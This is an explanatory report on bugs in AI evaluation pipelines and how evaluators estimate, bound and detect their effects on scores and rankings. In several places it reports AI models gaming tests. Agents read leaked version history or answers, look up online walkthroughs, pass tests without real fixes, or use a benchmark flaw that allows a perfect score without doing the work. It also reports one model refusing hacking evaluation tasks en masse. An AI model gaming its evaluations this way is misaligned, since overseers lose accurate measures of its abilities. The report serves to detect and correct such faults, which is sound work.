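# Known bugs in AI test pipelines: can targeted checks bound their effect?

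## What is a test pipeline, and what counts as a known defect in it?

Companies, research groups and government institutes measure AI models by giving them tasks and counting how many they complete. These counts appear in leaderboards and product announcements, and safety teams rely on them to argue that a model cannot yet do something dangerous. Software handles nearly all of the testing. It gives the model the task, carries out the actions the model chooses, checks the result and computes the score. Together, this software is the test pipeline, which researchers also call a harness.

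Evaluators often discover a bug in a test pipeline only after the tests have run. They can then repeat the whole evaluation, discard the result, or make a targeted check, which means examining selected runs, tasks or sections of code to find out what that bug did. How much such a check can establish depends a good deal on where in the pipeline the bug is.

### One run from start to finish

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects for a model to fix. Epoch AI, a research group, tests many models on it. Its methods page, *SWE-bench Verified*, gives enough detail to follow a single run, meaning one attempt by one model at one task.

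The run begins with the task text, a prompt that describes the issue, the repository, the available tools and the token budget (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), and forbids changes to the tests. The task text is defective when it omits something the scoring depends on. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example from Terminal-Bench, another coding benchmark, in which the task text requires a script but doesn't name a file path, while the tests check for it at one particular path.

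The prompt then goes to the model, usually through a hosting company's API, the interface that lets one program call another. In a newsletter article on the difficulties of benchmarking, Epoch AI compared several hosts serving the same open models. Some returned rate-limit errors, and others returned empty or cut-off answers. If an error persisted after retries, Epoch AI counted it as a wrong answer in this comparison, but it does not do so for its published scores.

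The scaffold is the software that passes the model's requests to its tools and returns the results. Epoch AI's scaffold is a simple loop with a command line and two editing tools, and it forces the model to submit its work once the model exceeds a token limit. In February 2026, Epoch AI fixed a bug that miscounted the tokens Google's models used for reasoning. Such a miscount can make a scaffold stop a run too early or too late.

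The tools act on an environment, here a Linux container that holds the repository. The evaluators cut the container's network access and delete the later version history, because it contains the human fix. Leftover data is a common fault at this stage. On some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading version history left behind by earlier runs.

Throughout the run, the pipeline saves a transcript of the messages, tool calls, tool outputs and any visible reasoning. When the model stops, the grader determines whether the run passed, in this case by running the project's unit tests. Software testers call the grader the oracle. Graders can be too rigid. One for CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research results, rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991….

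Analysis code then turns the verdicts into a published number. On SWE-bench Verified that number is a percentage, but the calculation can be more elaborate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from the evaluation group METR, reports how long humans take to complete tasks at which a model would succeed half the time. METR calculates this by fitting a curve to success rates across tasks of different lengths. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in the regularization, which constrains the fit. A mistake in the analysis code distorts the published number even if the grader judged every run correctly.

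Faults also arise where two components meet. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how far to trust evaluation scores, describe a 3,700-line pipeline that they built to compare AI agents on machine-learning research tasks. Its Python client and Go backend interpreted the data passed between them differently. One program computed the verdict, but a default value in the other (the value a program uses when it receives nothing else) masked it, so every script failure was recorded as a success. Unit tests, integration tests (which run the parts together) and inspection of the outputs all missed the fault, and only a forensic search of the database found it. Gilda and Gilda do not quantify the damage, but an evaluator could infer from the mechanism that the fault turns failures into successes and never the reverse, so every recorded success is in doubt.

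### Bugs, noise and design choices

A known defect is an identified fault in the pipeline that can make a recorded result differ from what a correct pipeline would have recorded. A false pass is a recorded success when the model did not succeed. A false fail is a recorded failure when the model did succeed or never got a fair test, for example because the host returned an error instead of an answer. To apply these definitions, evaluators need some account of what the pipeline was supposed to do. Scores can also change for reasons other than faults.

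Chance is one reason test scores can vary. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using two scaffolds and two temperature settings. They repeated each combination ten times, producing 60,000 transcripts. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and setting it to zero in theory removes that randomness, but scores still varied at zero.

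Repetition averages out this kind of variation, but not the error from a grader that rejects 96.12 every time. Intermittent faults are harder to distinguish from random variation. Rate-limit errors, for example, come and go, and look like noise in the scores alone. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, treats statistical instability and study defects as separate kinds of failure, and gives an example of a defect. An earlier version of that study had called models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, structurally inaccessible. The more likely cause was the study's own client program, which gave up after 60 seconds and logged anything slower as a connection failure. Many reasoning models write a long trace before they answer, so they could exceed that limit. Sarkar withdrew the finding but could not prove the cause, because the models were no longer available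 to test.

Chance also makes it hard to measure a bug's effect by fixing the bug and running everything again. Going by the figures from Bjarnason and colleagues, a two-point drop in the score can appear with no bug involved. Scoring the stored runs again avoids this problem, because the model's behaviour stays the same and only the faulty part changes.

Design choices are harder to separate from defects, and the scaffold is the main example. Epoch AI found that switching only the scaffold changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. In an earlier Epoch AI report, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) put the benefit of a good scaffold at up to 20%. GPT-4o, for instance, went from 23% to 33.2% with a different scaffold. Their widest gap was for DeepSeek's R1-0528, which scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools, while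 DeepSeek reported 57.6%. Because different organisations produced these two scores, other differences in setup may account for part of the gap.

The scaffolds all worked as their designers intended, but the designers intended different things, and the choice of scaffold can change which model ranks first. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models, with higher values for closer agreement. It reports values from 0.151 on one web-browsing benchmark (a very uncertain figure) to 0.852 on the hard version of CORE-Bench. It recommends testing with several scaffolds when the claim is about the underlying model. When the claim is about a product that combines a model with a scaffold, the scaffold is part of what the evaluators are measuring.

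Some failures are hard to classify. Brand and Denain saw some models fail runs because they often could not call the available tools. This is a poor match between model and scaffold if the tools worked as documented, but a defect if the scaffold garbled valid calls, and someone has to read the transcripts to tell which. Published corrections can also combine bug fixes with scaffold changes. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench after researchers fixed bugs and moved to a less constrained scaffold. Anthropic does not split the 53-point gain between the two, so it does not measure the effect of the bugs alone. Version numbers help by marking such changes. When Epoch AI overhauled its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly, and the group released the result as version 2.0.0 and retested key models.

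### Four facts about a defect

To work out how a defect changed a score, evaluators need to know which runs it could have affected, whether it raises or lowers scores, whether it affects some models more than others, and whether it acted before or after the model's last action. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, reports a case where all four are known.

The benchmark was τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. A simulated user makes requests, the agent changes a database, and the grader compares the final database with the one that a reference solution would produce. To do this, the grader resets the database and runs the reference solution in it, but never restores the agent's version. This doesn't affect τ-bench's own scoring, which uses a hash of the agent's database taken before the reset. Chen's pipeline scored each run separately after the session had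 ended, so it read the reference solution's correct result instead of the agent's.

A defect's reach is the set of runs it could have affected. Here the reach was all 4,320 runs, because the pipeline read every one too late. Reach is usually wider than the set of results that change. In this case, correcting the defect lowered the number of runs that passed the database check from 4,194 to 2,883, a drop equal to about 30% of all runs. By Epoch AI's account, its token-counting bug had a reach of zero among existing scores, because it did not apply to any model already evaluated. No further check is needed when there are good grounds for concluding that the reach is zero.

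Whether a defect raises or lowers scores depends on how it works. A database that already holds the reference solution looks like a solved task, so the fault Chen describes produced false passes. Without them, the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Other defects can cause errors in both directions. For example, state that carries over between runs can exhaust the memory and make a run fail, or it can give the next run the answer. These errors may cancel out in the average, so an unchanged average is weak evidence that such a defect was harmless.

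The fault lowered scores by 24 to 34 points, depending on the agent, and correcting it changed which agent came first. An equal loss for every agent would not have changed the ranking. Uneven effects can have ordinary causes. Anthropic reports that agents in several of METR's tasks were instructed to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction, including Claude, did worse than models that ignored it.

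What evaluators can repair depends on when the fault occurred. The fault in Chen's case struck after the agent had finished, so it didn't affect any of the agent's choices. Chen could therefore recover the true end states by replay, which means executing each run's stored actions again in a clean environment without calling the model. Replay can't repair a run in which a tool broke or an answer was cut off partway through, because everything the model did afterwards was a response to the fault. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens and then develop into different strategies. Evaluators can't tell from a damaged transcript what the model would have done in a working environment, so they have to run the task again or allow for either outcome.

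### Estimates and bounds

An estimate of a defect's effect is a best guess at its size, while a bound is a limit that the effect cannot exceed. Epoch AI gives both for the 16 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it leaves out because they do not run reliably on its machines. If a model solved all the other 484 tasks and would have failed all 16, leaving them out would raise its score from 96.8% to 100%, so the effect cannot exceed 3.2 points. For the estimate, Epoch AI removed the same tasks from GPT-5 Mini's results on the benchmark developers' leaderboard, which moved the score from 59.9% to 59.8%. At least one run on that leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16, which is another reason to expect an effect far below the limit.

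Knowing a model's score tightens the bound. A model that solves 60% of the 484 tasks would score 58.1% on the full 500 if it failed all 16 missing tasks, and 61.3% if it solved them all.

The estimate could be wrong if its evidence is unrepresentative, and that evidence comes from only one model, GPT-5 Mini. The bound does not depend on how hard the 16 tasks are, but like any bound on a defect, it requires a complete list of what the defect affects. If a seventeenth task was also unreliable and nobody noticed, the limit of 3.2 points no longer holds.

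### Why evaluators do not simply start again

A full repeat with a repaired pipeline would make much of this unnecessary, although the results would still be noisy. The most obvious obstacle is cost. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, which is related to SWE-bench Verified, costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives a cost of about $9,500 for a single evaluation on PaperBench, where agents replicate machine-learning papers. It also gives about $40,000 for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Repeating each run eight times, enough to control the noise, would cost roughly $320,000.

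METR makes six runs per task, around 1,000 in all. In theory these take about a day, but the process typically takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks or tasks need fixing, and people have to review suspicious runs.

Sometimes a test can't be repeated on the same model because the provider has withdrawn it. Of the eight models in Sarkar's main comparison, the provider withdrew four within ten weeks of the measurements. A provider can also revise a model without changing its name. In its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reports figures for the latest versions of earlier models and warns that these may differ slightly from the figures published at launch. If the model has been revised, repeating a test with a changed pipeline changes both the model and the pipeline.

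Outside testers who examine a model before its release face a deadline too. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which an AI model compiled and a person spot-checked, the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. A tester who finds a bug on the last day of a three-day window will probably have to work from the stored transcripts.

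## How much have defects changed scores and rankings?

Some researchers have measured the effect of defects by repairing a benchmark and rerunning the models, or by regrading old outputs with a better grader. In some cases, scores moved by a few percentage points and the ranking hardly changed. In others, a single fault changed scores by about 30 points, or a model moved from near the bottom of the ranking to near the top.

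### Faults worth tens of points

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for agent benchmarks and applies it to ten popular ones. Its two main requirements are that an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability under test, and that the grader should pass a run if and only if the agent solved the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks violated the first requirement, and seven violated the second.

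In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, 38% of the airline tasks are intentionally impossible. The customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The grader passes these runs if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that does nothing passes them all and scores 38%. An agent using GPT-4o scored 35%. The idle agent should score zero, so its score is inflated by 38 percentage points. In the retail section, only 6% of tasks are impossible, so an idle agent would score far lower.

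A real agent's score is inflated only by the impossible tasks that it passes without recognising them as impossible, so the GPT-4o agent's score was not necessarily 38 points too high. An agent that looks up the ticket rules and then refuses deserves its pass.

OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, had a fault that lowered scores. Many of its graders check for particular elements in live web pages, and changes to those pages after the benchmark's release broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered the section score of UI-TARS, an open-source agent, by 28 percentage points. The broken tasks make up 28% of the section, so this is about the largest loss they could cause, and the loss expected if UI-TARS would otherwise have solved all of them. The effect on the overall OSWorld score must be smaller, since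 Chrome is only one section.

KernelBench asks models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. Its grader tested each kernel on random numbers but never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues re-examined another team's reported kernels and found that the grader had overstated the share of correct ones by 31 points. In CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability, one grader searched the database log for a SLEEP command without checking that the command had run, which inflated scores by 32.5 points. The faults that Zhu and colleagues found in WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, had a much smaller effect on scores, between 1.4% and 5.2%.

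They also showed that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, without doing any of them. The tests are stored in a password-protected archive, but anyone can overwrite the files inside it without the password. An evaluator would have to search a particular model's transcripts for this trick to learn whether it had inflated that model's score.

### Repairing Terminal-Bench

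These figures come from a search for serious faults, so they are a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary round of repairs. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work on the command line. They found 28 that needed repair, fixed them instead of retiring them, and released the result as version 2.1. They then ran 19 agents, each consisting of one model and one scaffold, on both versions.

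In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instructions and the tests did not match. One task's tests required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions did not mention. Twelve tasks had drifted, meaning that a software package, website or other outside resource had changed since the release. Eight had environment problems, mostly limits on memory, time or processor cores that were too tight. Some tasks had more than one kind of defect.

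Individual agents' scores shifted by up to 12 percentage points. These pass rates, averaged over the agents, show that a few tasks account for most of the change.

| Task | Parts repaired | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | Tests | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | Instructions, environment, tests, resource limits | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| polyglot-rust-c | Tests | 5.0% | 66.7% |
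| torch-tensor-parallelism | Instructions, memory limit | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| sam-cell-seg | Instructions, tests | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| overfull-hbox | Reference solution | 53.3% | 36.7% |

The first five tasks make up about 63% of the total change. The old tests had often rejected agents' valid solutions to these tasks. The changes in the 28 repaired tasks add about four points to the average score across all 89 tasks.

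Pass rates fell on ten of the repaired tasks, with the largest drop on overfull-hbox. A broken build had left that task's tests with no correct answer to compare against, so they passed outputs that the repaired tests reject. Some of the smaller changes are probably the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, because the agents ran again on each version.

The ranking changed little. The Spearman correlation between the versions was 0.958 (95% confidence interval 0.881 to 0.979), where 1 means the rankings are identical. No agent moved more than three places.

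Part of the change in scores depends on how the maintainers fixed the defects. The Chinese developer Z.ai had earlier published a repaired version of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with corrected instructions for 11 tasks. Where instructions and tests disagreed, Z.ai rewrote the instructions to state what the tests check. Buchanan and colleagues more often loosened the tests to accept any correct solution, arguing that stating the tests' requirements gives the agent part of the answer. Both repairs remove the defect, but they can make a task differ in difficulty and so lead to different scores.

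### DeepSeek-R1 and the grade-school maths test

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third lowest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, before revision and second highest afterwards. Only about 5% of the questions were invalid, according to Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), who revised examples from fifteen benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They also found that label errors had hidden real weaknesses in leading models, which still failed some elementary word problems on the cleaned questions.

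The 5% covers ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. Truong and colleagues also checked the grading and found many more faults there. The grader compares the last number in a response with the answer key, and it treats "15.0" and "15" as different. On a question that gives its prices in dollars and cents, it accepted $7 and rejected $7.00. About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were invalid, 93% of them because of grading faults. Such faults could account for a jump as large as DeepSeek-R1's, since a model that habitually writes its answers in a format the grader rejects loses marks for reasons unrelated to maths.

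Reading thousands of questions to find such faults is expensive, so Truong and colleagues developed a way to pick out suspicious ones from the scores alone. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, holding a 1 for a correct answer and a 0 for a wrong one. Leaderboards usually rank models by their average, which treats the average as a sufficient summary of ability. If that is so, and if answers to different questions are independent once ability is fixed, the Rasch model from educational testing must hold:

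P(model i answers question j correctly) = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Under this formula, a more able model has a better chance on every question, so models that get one question right should tend to get the others right. A question that correlates negatively with the rest breaks this pattern. A wrong answer key can easily cause this, because the grader then marks models wrong for solving the problem correctly.

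The method uses three statistics: a question's average correlation with the other questions, the strength of those associations relative to chance, and its correlation with the total score. Truong and colleagues used the average correlation to choose 50 questions from each of nine benchmarks for experts to read. On the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws. On GSM8K, the expert also found 16 invalid questions that Vendrow and colleagues had missed.

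None of the three statistics found every invalid question. They can also flag a good question that tests a different skill from the rest, because the method assumes that all the questions measure a single ability. The method needs many different models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. Those models must give different results, because if a fault makes every model fail a question, that column of the table is all zeros and can't be correlated with anything.

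### Why one ranking survived and the other did not

Suppose two models would score 70% and 66% on a correct pipeline. A defect that lowers both scores by five points leaves the first model four points ahead. If it lowers the first score by six points and the second by only one, the recorded scores are 64% and 65%, and the order is reversed. A defect reverses the order of two models when it lowers the better model's score more than the other's and the difference is larger than the gap between their true scores.

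Few real defects lower every model's score equally. A task that no model can pass doesn't lower the score of a model that would have failed it anyway, so the strongest models usually lose the most. This narrows the gaps between scores but tends to preserve the ranking. Terminal-Bench broadly fits this pattern. Of its 28 repaired tasks, 19 were hard, and the two weakest agents scored slightly lower after the repairs. A straight line fitted to all 19 agents gives a gain of 3.7 points for an agent that had scored 40% and 5.3 points for one that had scored 80%. Those gains are too similar to reorder agents whose original scores were far apart.

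Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, gained over seven points more than the line predicts and climbed three places. Moves like that can occur even with a correlation of 0.958, so the correlation gives little assurance about the order of two agents with nearly equal scores, which are often the ones people want to compare.

Answer format has little to do with mathematical ability, so the GSM8K grader could mark down a strong model but not a weaker one. Leading models also get nearly everything right on GSM8K, so only a few points separate most of them. Scores are similarly close at the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Earlier work cited by Zhu and colleagues found that agents had passed 5.2% of that benchmark's tasks without a correct fix, and that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result.

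A defect's effect can also depend on the scaffold. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 environments lacked a system package, which caused Claude Code to crash but may not affect scaffolds that don't use the package. Z.ai's repairs to the environments, including installing the package, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9% before any change to the instructions.

A grading fault may also affect models differently depending on how much they use tools. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a fault in the grader for two benchmarks on reading scientific figures and charts. The grader, a model called Claude Sonnet 4, sometimes returned badly formatted verdicts, particularly when grading long records of tool use. This lowered scores, presumably most for the models that used tools most. Anthropic switched to a newer grader and re-evaluated its earlier models with it, so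 that old and new models could be compared using the same grader.

### Memory and time limits

Memory and time limits can affect models unequally even when the whole pipeline works as intended. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company measured this after its Terminal-Bench scores did not match the official leaderboard and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Anthropic's cluster killed a container as soon as it exceeded the resources specified for the task, while the leaderboard's hosting provider allowed brief excesses.

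Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold at six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. Allowing three times the specified resources cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in the score was within the noise (p = 0.40). Most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway, so counting them would have greatly overstated the damage to the score.

Removing the limit altogether cut errors by another 1.6 points but raised successes by almost four, because agents could install large packages and run tests that need a lot of memory. The score was six points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting (p < 0.01). In a similar experiment on SWE-bench, with 227 problems and ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

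In one Terminal-Bench task, which requires fitting a Bayesian network, a tight memory limit can favour some AI models over others. Some begin by installing the standard Python data-science packages and run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations.

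Time limits can matter even more. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview about four times the usual time on Terminal-Bench and applied the version 2.1 repairs available at that point, the model's score rose from 82% to 92.1%. With the same changes, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold rose from 68.3% to 75.3%, so the gap between the two grew from 13.7 to 16.8 points. Because Anthropic changed the tasks and the time limit together, these figures do not show how much each contributed.

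Buchanan and colleagues varied the time limit separately. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's baseline scaffold. When they allowed up to 32 times as long, most of that gap closed, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to five. Much of Codex's advantage therefore came from speed. Over half of all failed runs on version 2.1 ended at the time limit, but the share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI scaffold to 68% with Claude Code. The hosting service's speed also matters, because a model on a slower service takes fewer steps before time runs out.

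A resource limit is clearly a defect if it stops a correct solution from passing. Buchanan and colleagues therefore set each limit they repaired to at least one and a half times what the reference solution and the tests need. Above that minimum, they kept the limits close to what each task's author had intended, because a more generous limit can make a task easier.

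## How are defects found, and how many stay hidden?

A check on one bug bounds only that bug's effect on the score. Unnoticed faults in the same pipeline can still push the score's error beyond that bound. Evaluators find faults by having people or AI models audit the tasks and by reading transcripts of completed runs. These searches have found a great many faults, but fewer researchers have measured how many they miss.

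### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro is a coding benchmark with 731 public tasks, which its developers extracted automatically from the change histories of software projects. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026, after giving up on SWE-bench Verified, and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind the withdrawal.

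An automated filter first read each task's instructions, tests and attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then covered those 286. In one, AI agents investigated each task inside its code repository, where they could run the tests and study the surrounding code. This access matters because a project's conventions can clarify an instruction that looks ambiguous by itself. After several passes by the agents, a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

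In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each task. They formed an opinion from the instructions, tests and reference solution before looking at the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken.

Most of the faults produce false fails, because the tests require details the instructions never mention or the instructions mislead the model. Tests that barely check the requested feature produce false passes instead. The engineers named these weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in 4.1%. A possible reason is that a wrongly failed run leaves an error message to investigate, but an incomplete fix that passes does not.

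The two reviews agreed on the category of fault in 74% of cases. The engineers largely agreed with the filter on the separate question of whether a task was broken, since "not broken" was not their most common label for any of the 286 tasks.

Leading models score 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. A model that passed every sound task and no broken one would score between 66% and 73%, so these models must pass some broken tasks. Lenient tests would explain part of this. A model may also guess an unstated requirement or reproduce the original code from its training data.

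OpenAI does not report checking the 445 tasks that the filter let through, so its estimate that about 30% of tasks are broken covers only faults the filter could detect. If one in ten of those tasks were also broken, the engineers' count of broken tasks would rise from 249 to about 293, or 40% of the benchmark.

An earlier audit, Jonathan Gabor's *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026), avoided this limitation. It used Claude to help examine 100 randomly chosen tasks. Many had tests that hardly touched the required feature. One task asked for registration without an email address, yet both of its tests supplied one. Another task's tests dated from when the project itself had a bug, so a correct solution would fail them. A reader who replied to Gabor reports auditing the whole set and finding 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. That range excludes tasks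 whose tests are too lenient, so it is compatible with OpenAI's higher figure.

### AI models as auditors

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a cheaper method than using five engineers per task. It consists of one long prompt that gives a language model the four parts of a task (the instruction, the reference solution, the grading script and the environment) and asks it to find contradictions between them. The model works out what the task requires, traces the reference solution and the grading script, and looks for missing information and software. It counts two findings as one defect if a single fix would remove both. For each finding, it cites the supporting lines of code so that an expert can check it.

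Tu and colleagues applied BenchGuard to ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that had already gone through several rounds of expert review. The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 defects. One instruction named the wrong data file. Another asked for a list of drugs in a chemical notation, but the grading script searched for the drugs' ordinary names.

The second test used 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench. Experts had independently revised 17 of them, and Tu and colleagues split the revisions into 24 issues. The table counts only findings that identify the exact cause.

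| Auditing model | ScienceAgentBench, task files only (of 12) | ScienceAgentBench, with an agent's program (of 12) | BIXBench, task files only (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Any of the five | 11 | 12 | 20 |

The ScienceAgentBench columns are weak evidence of recall, the share of real defects that a search finds. The 12 defects came from BenchGuard's own audit, so the list leaves out any defect it missed. BIXBench is a fairer test because the experts worked separately. The best single model found just over half of the BIXBench issues, and the five models together found 83%. If partial matches count, where a model flags the right area but not the exact cause, the five found 23 of the 24.

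The experts also missed defects. One reference solution silently drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. All five models flagged this, but the experts had not.

Auditing the 50 tasks with all five models cost less than $15 and took under 12 minutes, but it produced 383 findings. Tu and colleagues took less than an hour to sort through the 272 that matched nothing on the experts' list. They kept 24 as strong candidates, and removing duplicates left five problems.

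In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) worked on a far larger scale, using an agent that can open files and run commands to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported a major issue, one that makes a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. About half of the issues in the safety benchmarks were in the grading, which often relies on a language model or a complicated rubric.

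When people checked 56 of the auditor's major findings, 73% were correct and 91% were at least partly correct. To test recall, Wang and colleagues compared its findings with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently proposed for 22 tasks. Excluding four routine repairs left 21 issues. The auditor had found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. The maintainers' list was also incomplete, since version 2.1 eventually repaired 28 tasks. The 25.7% figure therefore includes some false alarms and omits some real defects, and the samples are too small to show which error is larger.

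Wang and colleagues audited eight benchmarks a second time, giving the auditor transcripts as well as task files. On average, only 53% of the major issues found in the second audit had also been flagged as major in the first. Some faults, such as an outside resource that has changed, show up only when an agent tries to do the task.

### Reading the transcripts

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old transcripts for passes that models had obtained by cheating. It had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it used language models as reviewers. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), the prompt gives each reviewer the full transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a rubric of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. The rubric includes examples of what does and does not count, and an "other"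 category for anything new. For each suspected case, the reviewer returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. Three different models review each transcript, and CAISI reported cases where their average confidence was at least 5.

The reviewers traced cheating to several kinds of pipeline fault. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the agent must recover a secret string, GPT-5 and o3 solved a few challenges by looking up published walkthroughs, which they could reach because the environment had internet access. CAISI also found that it had left one challenge's secret string in a configuration file that agents could read. In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server hang by exploiting a particular vulnerability. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the grader accepted the result because it checked only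 whether the server had stopped responding.

On SWE-bench Verified, o3 passed two tasks after reading newer versions of the code it was meant to fix, and o4-mini passed five with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem. CAISI ran five models once each on 498 tasks, so these seven cases are about 0.3% of the runs. People confirmed every successful case that CAISI reported, which protects against false alarms. CAISI says the reviewers may have missed other cases and gives no figure for recall.

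Some serious problems can be found without using a language model. In *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts from nine unnamed models, which had each attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times. Researchers first read some failed runs from ten tasks, then measured the length of every transcript. About 30% of one model's transcripts were close to 800 messages long. In these, 95% of the model's messages were variations of a refusal, usually entered through the tool for submitting answers. The model had called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

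When the model refused a task, the pipeline recorded the run as a failure. A refusal is the model's behaviour and not necessarily a software fault, but these failures were no evidence that the model lacked the skill. The UK AI Security Institute concluded that it could not say whether the model could solve tasks it had never attempted.

The institute then used GPT-4.1 to look for subtler signs of giving up. In each prompt, the researchers gave the model one message from a transcript and one statement, such as a claim that the task was impossible, and asked only whether the message contained that statement or an equivalent. Checking single messages was more reliable than checking whole transcripts. The researchers confirmed the results only by spot checks, and said that statistical validation would have been better.

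*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to do such a validation. People label a sample that includes runs the reviewing model did not flag, so that they can count its misses, ideally without seeing the model's output. In the paper's example, a keyword search for words such as "sorry" missed refusals that used different wording. A language model with written definitions of each kind of refusal did much better, with an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 transcripts (F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect). Checking the results also revealed models that gave up by declaring a task unsolvable, and Dubois and colleagues widened their definition of a refusal to include them.

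Refusals are fairly easy to recognise. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on four harder problems: tasks whose answer was available to the model, tasks it could pass by guessing, broken tools, and unclear answer formats. Recall against human labels ranged from 93% for GPT-5.4 on guessing to 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on broken tools. The 17% figure is very uncertain because people had confirmed only ten cases of broken tools.

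GPT-5.4 caught 74% of the broken tools, but only 16% of its flags for that problem were correct. Failed commands are common in any long run, and to tell which ones matter, a reviewer needs to know how the benchmark is supposed to work. CORE-Bench, for instance, deliberately leaves software packages for the agent to install, and GPT-5.4 often flagged this as a fault. Mohl and colleagues did little to tune their prompts, so a more careful set-up or a newer model may do better.

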